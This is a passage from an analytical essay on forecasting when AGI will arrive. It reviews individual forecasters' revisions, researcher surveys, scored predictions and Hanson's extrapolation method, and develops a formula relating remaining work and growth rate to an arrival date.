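Between 2015 and 2024, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving moved by only five years, while the date for a 10% chance moved by seventeen. In 2015 he gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. He raised that to 10% in 2020 and 25% in 2024.

Irpan admitted in 2020 that the exact years came from gut feeling. He revised his forecast that year partly to correct the spacing between its dates. The 2015 version put five years between the 10% and 50% dates and twenty between the 50% and 90% dates, which he now thought absurdly lopsided.

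He had also read Yudkowsky's essay, several years late, and decided that he had made the mistake it describes. He had not properly allowed for research tools getting better, and he thought this "deserved shaving off a few years", a modest error in a forecast of thirty-five years. This is only one man's guess about himself, but estimates of how far the argument from difficulty can distort a practitioner's forecast are rare.

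His other reasons had little to do with toil. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected, and GPT-3 could do more than he expected. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute, and he raised that to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024. The change he called the biggest concerned reason A, the missing idea. In 2015 he'd had no idea how anyone would build AGI, but in 2020 he could see how it might happen with some luck.

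In 2020 Irpan also made a small forecast based on how hard a task seemed, and it was wrong. GPT-3 only predicted the next piece of text, and he guessed that changing its training to give it intentions would be much harder than it sounded. OpenAI instead kept the same training objective and trained on examples of instructions paired with good responses. A model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size then outperformed the original. Irpan conceded in 2024 that pretending to follow a user's intent was close enough to following it, and that achieving this had not been much harder than preparing the examples.

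In 2020, he described how AGI might come early if a popular AI product earned enough to pay for larger models, which would then improve the product. He called this unlikely because so many things had to go right, but by 2024 he thought they all had. He still left his date for a 50% chance of AGI at 2045, because he thought AGI would take a while if scaling stopped working. The tools had by then improved about as fast as he had expected, so he had no further correction to make for them.

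He had also expected faster progress in transfer learning, in which practice on some tasks speeds up learning of another. Others report being surprised only by how fast AI has advanced. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared with comments from its signatories. In one, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". A forecaster who is always surprised in the same direction should have revised her forecasts more each time. But a statement asking for ways to pace AI development will attract people who have found it alarmingly fast, so her experience may not be typical.

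### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid relying on one person's forecast, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Those asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers expected an even chance of it in about 45 years, while those asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation* expected an even chance in about 120 years.

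A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 75-year gap must come from how people thought about the question. Those who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including the one they expected machines to take over last, and this may have brought more obstacles to mind.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a probability or a number of years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked some researchers how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and asked others how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% or 90% likely. Those who answered in years gave waits 57% shorter. At that rate, a wait of 50 years based on the first group's answers would be about 21 years based on the second's.

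| Year of survey | Researchers | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Every task | About 2061 |
| 2016 | The same group | Every occupation | About 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same group | Every occupation | 2116 |

The 2019 question comes closest to the definition of AGI used here, because it required machines to do those tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 conference authors, and about a fifth replied. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so probably few of them were training the largest models.

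The 2019 survey also included 49 of the 2016 respondents, who answered the same question again. The date by which they gave AGI an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance, but there is no sign that three more years of experience had led them to expect AGI sooner. Yet researchers had become more optimistic about particular tasks. For example, the expected date of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Researchers evidently don't forecast AGI by adding up the tasks that remain.

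The large change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date by which practitioners expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The later survey drew on more conferences, which may explain some of the difference. Training runs were still slow and unreliable in 2023, so the shift can't have come from the work becoming easy. The obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

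#### The 2026 expert panel

A more recent estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is easier to meet than the one used here because it leaves out manual work, but it is stricter in other respects.

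The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in April and May gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the date with an even chance in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median of 2047.

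### Did difficulty drive the answers?

A median date doesn't show why respondents gave the answers they did. A researcher who answers 2060 may be thinking of months spent on failed training runs, a missing idea, or robots, or may have no particular reason.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, came closer to asking for the reasons behind forecasts. About three-quarters of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is a version of reason A, and like any claim that an idea is missing, it doesn't imply a date for AGI.

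The Forecasting Research Institute's panel collects respondents' reasons for their forecasts. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), uses 1.7 million words of these explanations to describe the reasoning behind fast and slow forecasts, and the 2026 survey also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. A researcher could test the argument from difficulty by comparing the AGI dates given by respondents who cited laborious work with everyone else's. If the dates were the same, the labour would have had little influence on them. If that group's dates were later, the researcher could check over time whether its short-term forecasts were also too slow.

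There is some evidence that first-hand experience of building AI doesn't determine when a person expects AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. People who work together like this face much the same difficulties, so their forecasts must differ for some other reason, such as how they expect those difficulties to change.

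### Forecasts that have come due

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be scored until its date has passed, but many smaller forecasts already can be. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

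| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
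| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did worse than the first two rows suggest. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he scored himself harshly and reported that most forecasters, including him, had rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

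The most striking miss was researchers' forecast for mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. He also writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

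Other scored forecasts look more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Their only large miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. These misses also underestimated progress, but forecasts made a year or less ahead were not far wrong.

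The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament that began in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, scores on three AI tests and the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which domain experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four questions, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%.

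Those four results were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The four misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress on some hard engineering problems, so they weren't simply pessimistic about such work. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the average forecaster did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

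#### How a year of hard work can mislead

Todd said he was wrong partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

People who do the work can easily make this mistake. Suppose a team spends an exhausting year raising a score from 2% to 4%. If the score keeps rising two points a year, it will take another 48 years to reach 100%. If it doubles every year instead, it will pass 60% in four years, though it can't double again after that because the maximum is 100%. The year's effort and the two-point gain are the same in both cases, so they can't show which calculation is right, but several years of scores could.

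His other error was to treat the faster progress since 2024 as possibly temporary, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge in early 2025, and extrapolating the new pace would have been more accurate only because that pace lasted.

### What nobody would manage in two years

Yudkowsky tried a different test at a conference in early 2017. He asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. By his account, the panel was silent at first, and then two of them answered, more tentatively than when they had said AGI was decades away.

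One answer was a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

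Both predictions came true. By February 2019, about a month after the deadline, language models had reached only about 70% on Winograd schemas. A model scored 90% later that year, so the forecaster was right by less than twelve months. The dishwasher task took far longer. In January 2026, nine years after the question, the robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher by itself, though only in one kitchen, which is still far from being able to do it in any home.

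So the two researchers were right about the next two years. Their difficulty answering matters more to Yudkowsky's argument, since he thought people who couldn't say what would be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about several decades.

Forecasters can be confident that AGI is more than two years away without being able to name a single ability that is unlikely to arrive by then, because AGI needs many abilities at once. Suppose it needed twenty, each with an 80% chance of arriving within two years, independently of the others. The chance of having all twenty by then would be about 1%. But the abilities may not arrive independently. Training on large amounts of text produced translation, programming and the ability to solve Winograd schemas together. The more often one method produces several abilities, the less a long list of missing abilities justifies confidence that AGI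 is far off.

### Forecasts that came too early

Practitioners have also made the opposite mistake, and some of the most famous AI forecasts predicted advances far too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be solved within a generation.

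These researchers wrote programs on computers that were very slow by modern standards. They knew as well as anyone how hard the work was, but that didn't lead them to forecast that AGI was far off.

One explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In an experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 55. Even assuming everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. People planned how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken them before. They did not underestimate the time other people's projects would take in the same way.

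This fits the pattern in Todd's scores fairly well. Company leaders' forecasts of their own projects were a little too early, while forecasts by experts who were mostly predicting other people's work were too late. Leaders also want to impress investors, so the planning fallacy may not be the main reason their forecasts were early.

Several recent forecasts were also too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. A grade of "missed" doesn't distinguish an error of one year from an error of twenty. By Todd's estimate,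 developments that company leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months, so several of their misses were short delays.

Lists of failed AGI forecasts are also one-sided, because until AGI exists, a forecast can only fail by being too early. A forecast of AGI in 1985 failed once that year passed without it, but a forecast of 2060 can only prove too late if AGI arrives sooner. The lists would therefore contain only optimists even if pessimists were wrong just as often.

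Forecasts about smaller goals don't have this bias, because people have reached those goals, and the forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Simon and Newell's forecast for chess was 29 years too early. The researchers of 2024 appear to have been 28 years too late about mathematics, and Coulom expected superhuman Go to take ten years when it took two. Shifting all three forecasts in the same direction would have made at least one of them worse.

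### Why short-term scores don't settle AGI dates

Even the people who predicted the last 18 months best may not be able to date AGI precisely, because the same proportional error causes a longer delay in a longer forecast. Company leaders would be the natural choice if we went by recent accuracy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If their forecasts need stretching by the factor of one to three that Todd found, a six-month forecast would be late by at most a year, but a five-year forecast would put AGI anywhere from 2030 to 2040.

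The error in these forecasts might not be the same over longer periods either. A developer can foresee the next six months because the next model is often already in training. When forecasting five years ahead, company leaders have to guess like everyone else about funding, chip supply and which ideas are still missing.

Skill at short-term forecasting also doesn't guarantee skill at long-term forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, including those from AI. The long-term questions were about catastrophes rather than when AGI will arrive, but they raise the same problem. Sarma and colleagues also call the shortage of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field.

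The scored questions are also mostly about tasks whose results a program can check. Forecasters most underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, and were much closer on the use of AI at work. If the remaining obstacles to AGI are mostly tasks that a program can check, the experts' median forecast of 2050 is probably too late. The misses on mathematics are weaker evidence of this if the obstacles are mostly physical work, judgement and learning on the job.

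Opinion has moved in both directions, even among people who follow AI closely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus with nearly 2,000 responses. In 2020, the median response put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026, the median was 2033, although that was two years later than the site's median a year before.

The tournament's next batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91), which is hardly any evidence.

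## Turning present difficulty into a date

To turn the difficulty of today's work into a date, a forecaster needs to estimate how much work is left and how fast the pace of work is changing. A short formula combines the two estimates. The inputs below are invented, so the results illustrate how a date depends on difficulty and are not forecasts of AGI.

### The formula

Let W be the number of years the remaining work would take at today's pace. Someone who says "at this rate it will take fifty years" is estimating W. Let g be the continuous rate at which yearly output grows, so output t years from now is e^(gt) times today's. When g is 0.1, output rises by about 10.5% a year.

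If today's output counts as 1 a year, the work completed by year T is the area under the output curve, which is (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g. AGI arrives when this equals W:

(e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g = W

Multiplying both sides by g, adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives

T = ln(1 + gW) ÷ g

If g is zero, output stays at 1 and T is simply W.

With W = 50 and g = 0.2, for example, gW is 10, the logarithm of 11 is 2.4, and T is 12 years.

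| g | Yearly change in output | Wait if W = 50 | Wait if W = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −2% | Never | Never |
| −0.01 | −1% | 69 years | Never |
| 0 | None | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | +11% | 17.9 years | 62 years |
| 0.2 | +22% | 12.0 years | 34.5 years |
| 0.5 | +65% | 6.5 years | 15.6 years |

g is negative if advances get harder faster than the tools improve. At −0.02, all future output adds up to only 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years' worth, a total that the field approaches but never reaches.

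The last column applies if someone has underestimated the remaining work a hundredfold. AGI then arrives nine years later than they expected if g = 0.5, 44 years later if g = 0.1, and 4,950 years later if g = 0. Once gW is well above 1, each further tenfold increase in W adds about 2.3 ÷ g years. So even a bad misjudgement of the difficulty changes the date little if growth is fast, but a lot if growth is slow.

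The formula can also be solved for W. If AGI is fifty years away and g is 0.2, W is about 110,000 years. Few people who complain about failed training runs mean that the remaining work would take 110,000 years at the current pace. Someone who says "fifty years" because the work is slow has more likely assumed, without noticing, that g is near zero.

### Forecasts in which growth does nearly all the work

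Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used similar reasoning in *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the scenario *AI 2027*. They guessed how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help or more training compute, a kind of W, and then adjusted for the speed-up from AI. They estimated that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers, but is faster and runs in many copies, to one that is vastly better than those researchers. They forecast that AI would make progress 25 times as fast at the start of that period and 250 times as fast at the end, which cut the 19 years to about four months. The next step, to an AI far better than people at every mental task, fell from 95 years to five months.

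Their 80% range for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million. The assumed speed-up is large enough to shorten the central estimate to months, but their range of dates for the last step still extends beyond 2100. Even at the 2,000-fold speed-up they estimate for the end of that step, a million years of work would take 500 years.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal found a more extreme case in the same project's forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One version started from AI that could do 15-minute programming tasks. The task length doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite by then, whatever it was at the start. When a reader reran the simulation from 15 *nanoseconds* instead, the most common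 arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

A defender could reply that nobody would assume such acceleration for an AI that could manage only nanoseconds of work. That is reasonable, but the acceleration then needs other evidence, and titotal found the arguments for this curve weak. Assuming fast enough growth can make present difficulty irrelevant, so a low sensitivity to W is only as trustworthy as the estimate of g.

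### Hanson's constant pace

A well-known estimate based on researchers' own sense of how far they had come rests on the opposite assumption, that g is zero. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, guessed that twenty years of work in his part of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Others with twenty years in the field roughly agreed, and he concluded that at least a century remained at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries".

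His arithmetic is sound. If the first 5% of the distance took twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years and 380 remain, and if the first 10% did, 180 remain. He kept asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same extrapolation to the 15 or so answers he collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020. But machine-learning researchers answered much the same question in a 2016 survey, and their 107 usable answers gave a median of only 36 years from 2020.

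Hanson defended his method in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that when people think about AI in the abstract, they trust simple theories and neglect messy details, which is why they give a much later date for people losing their jobs than for machines doing every task. A researcher who has worked on one set of problems for twenty years, he argued, knows which obstacles remain. He also asked people to judge their field as they had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't pick out the parts that had gone well.

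The last precaution is a good one, and he is right that direct forecasts are inconsistent. His preference for veterans is harder to defend. In the 2016 survey, the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield gave answers implying 142 more years, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 24. Veterans may well be wiser, but if progress has been speeding up, the arithmetic alone will make their answers imply longer waits.

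Suppose a field's output has grown at g = 0.1 for decades and will keep growing at that rate, and that 164 years of work remain at today's pace. The field will finish in 29 years, by the formula. A researcher who joined twenty years ago has seen the field cover 5% of the distance and would expect another 380 years by extrapolating in a straight line. One who joined five years ago would expect 209. Both have judged the past correctly, but the first researcher's estimate is longer because it averages in more of the slow years.

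This might also explain why some researchers reported 5 or 10% in twenty years while their profession expected human-level AI in thirty or forty. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, lists several possible reasons, including that people may not think of steady exponential growth as "acceleration". This explanation is limited, since at g = 0.1 the field gets more than seven times as much done a year at the end of twenty years as at the beginning, and a veteran would probably notice. Grace also suggests that Hanson's small, conversational survey may have drawn answers that agreed with his own views.

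Extrapolating from "current rates of progress" has a further problem. In the decades Hanson's respondents described, chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly a thousandfold every twenty years. If their steady progress depended on that growth, another 380 years of it would need chips about 10⁵⁷ times as dense, which is physically impossible. Either progress will slow long before then, or these percentages shouldn't be extrapolated in a straight line. The second seems likelier, because human brains achieve general intelligence with far less computing than that.

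Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience stops being relevant if the "regime" changes, meaning the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives. By that standard his method no longer applies, because frontier laboratories have multiplied their staff and computing, and AI now does part of the research. Even among his own respondents, all three who addressed acceleration in 2012 reported none, but four of the six who addressed it later reported some. In a later, undated answer, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson put his median date for AGI at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. He no longer cited the percentages, and argued instead that impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 and that AI still earned a tiny and slowly rising share of what the economy pays for work.

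### Where the formula fails

If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, W is undefined, because no amount of today's work is sure to produce that idea. Hanson's method has the same weakness, because his percentages are fractions of the total research needed for human-level AI, and in the 2019 interview he agreed that nobody has a good sense of how much that is. He still thought veterans could tell that the field was not almost there.

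A forecaster can estimate the wait for missing ideas separately from the time the known work takes. With W = 50 and g = 0.5, the known work takes 6.5 years. At the earlier illustrative rate of one important idea every five years, the chance that one missing idea has arrived by then is 73%, and the chance that two have is 37%. AGI requires both the work and the ideas, so if the last idea arrives after the work is done, a higher g would not have brought AGI sooner unless faster work also produces ideas sooner.

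#### Growth that changes

The formula holds g constant for the whole wait, but a pace that depends on growing budgets may not last. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this for METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that AI completes half the time. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. They assumed that compute alone limits research, so AI labour could not make up for a shortage of chips.

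A slowdown lengthens the wait far more when a lot of work is left. Suppose g is 0.5 for three years and then falls to zero, so that output stays at about 4.5 times today's level. With W = 50, the wait rises from 6.5 years to 12.6. With W = 5,000, it rises from 15.6 years to more than 1,100. The result that a hundredfold error in W adds only nine years depends on growth continuing for the full 15.6 years.

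Growth can also speed up. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Based on this finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that an AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. They changed their dates mainly because of a measurement of pace, although nobody had reported that the work felt easier.

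A measurement of pace can also be evidence about W. An Anthropic survey suggested that the company's model Mythos Preview made employees work four times as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that if this were true, the expected wait for fully automated coding would fall from four years to about 1.3. Almost all of that change comes from concluding that AI is already further along, and little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

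#### Output that isn't one quantity

Hanson's respondents worked in different subfields and reported very different progress. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) as having passed human level twenty years earlier. It puts natural language processing at 20% of the way there, robotic grasping at less than 1%, and explanations that people can understand at less than 0.5%. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But an AGI that can do almost all valuable work needs nearly all the necessary abilities, so its arrival date depends on the slowest of them to develop.

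Each ability can have its own W and g. If language was 20% finished after twenty years, it had 80 years of work left at that pace, which would take 7.4 years at g = 0.5. If grasping was 1% finished after the same time, it had 1,980 years of work left, which would take 92 years at g = 0.05. These growth rates are made up, but averaging the two fields would give a date that is wrong for both.

Even a single ability can be measured in different units. Suppose AGI needs methods 1,000 times as efficient as today's, and efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with one estimate for AI. Someone who measures progress by efficiency itself gets g = 0.92 and W of about 1,090 years. Someone who counts doublings of efficiency sees a steady pace, so g is zero and W is 7.5 years. Both correctly get a wait of 7.5 years. The result is wrong if W comes from one unit and g from the other. Combining W = 1,090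 with g = 0 gives a wait of about 1,090 years, and combining W = 7.5 with g = 0.92 gives little more than two.

#### Time that labour can't shorten

Some of the work has to wait for experiments, no matter how many people or AI agents are available. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that making coding 100 times as fast would make progress in methods only about five times as fast. Redwood Research estimated that if staff worked four times as fast, methods would improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Its best guess was that Mythos Preview made staff only about 1.55 times as fast.

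Suppose 5 of the 50 years consist of long training runs and tests that can start only when everything else is finished. At g = 0.5, the other 45 years of work take 6.3 years, and the total wait is 11.3 years instead of 6.5. A higher g shortens the first part, but the total can't fall below five years.

### Which difficulties belong where

How a complaint about difficulty affects the date depends on whether it describes the amount of work, its rate of growth, or neither. The table starts from W = 50 and g = 0.2, which give a wait of 12 years, and changes one thing at a time.

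| Difficulty | Enters as | Invented example | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable training | W | Failed runs double the remaining work | 15 years |
| Expense of GPUs and energy | g | Growth falls to 0.1 | 18 years |
| Teaching one skill at a time | W | Every year adds a year's work to the list | 13 years |
| Each advance takes more effort than the last | g | Growth falls to −0.01 | 69 years |
| A missing idea | Neither | The idea takes 20 years to turn up | 20 years |
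| Frontier work always feels hard | Neither | No change | 12 years |

Unreliable training can also affect g. If failed runs waste half of everyone's effort today and better tools gradually eliminate that waste, output will grow as a result. A forecaster who has already left the waste out of W would double-count the improvement by including that growth in g. Similarly, if an estimate of W already allows for later problems being harder than present ones, g shouldn't include that effect too.

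The row on teaching skills one at a time bears on Patel's argument that piecemeal training can't lead to AGI soon. If the economy keeps producing new things to learn fast enough to occupy all of today's developers, they never catch up unless their output grows. At g = 0.2 they catch up after 13 years, only one year later than if the list of things to learn were fixed. For developers never to catch up, the list would have to grow as fast as their output does.
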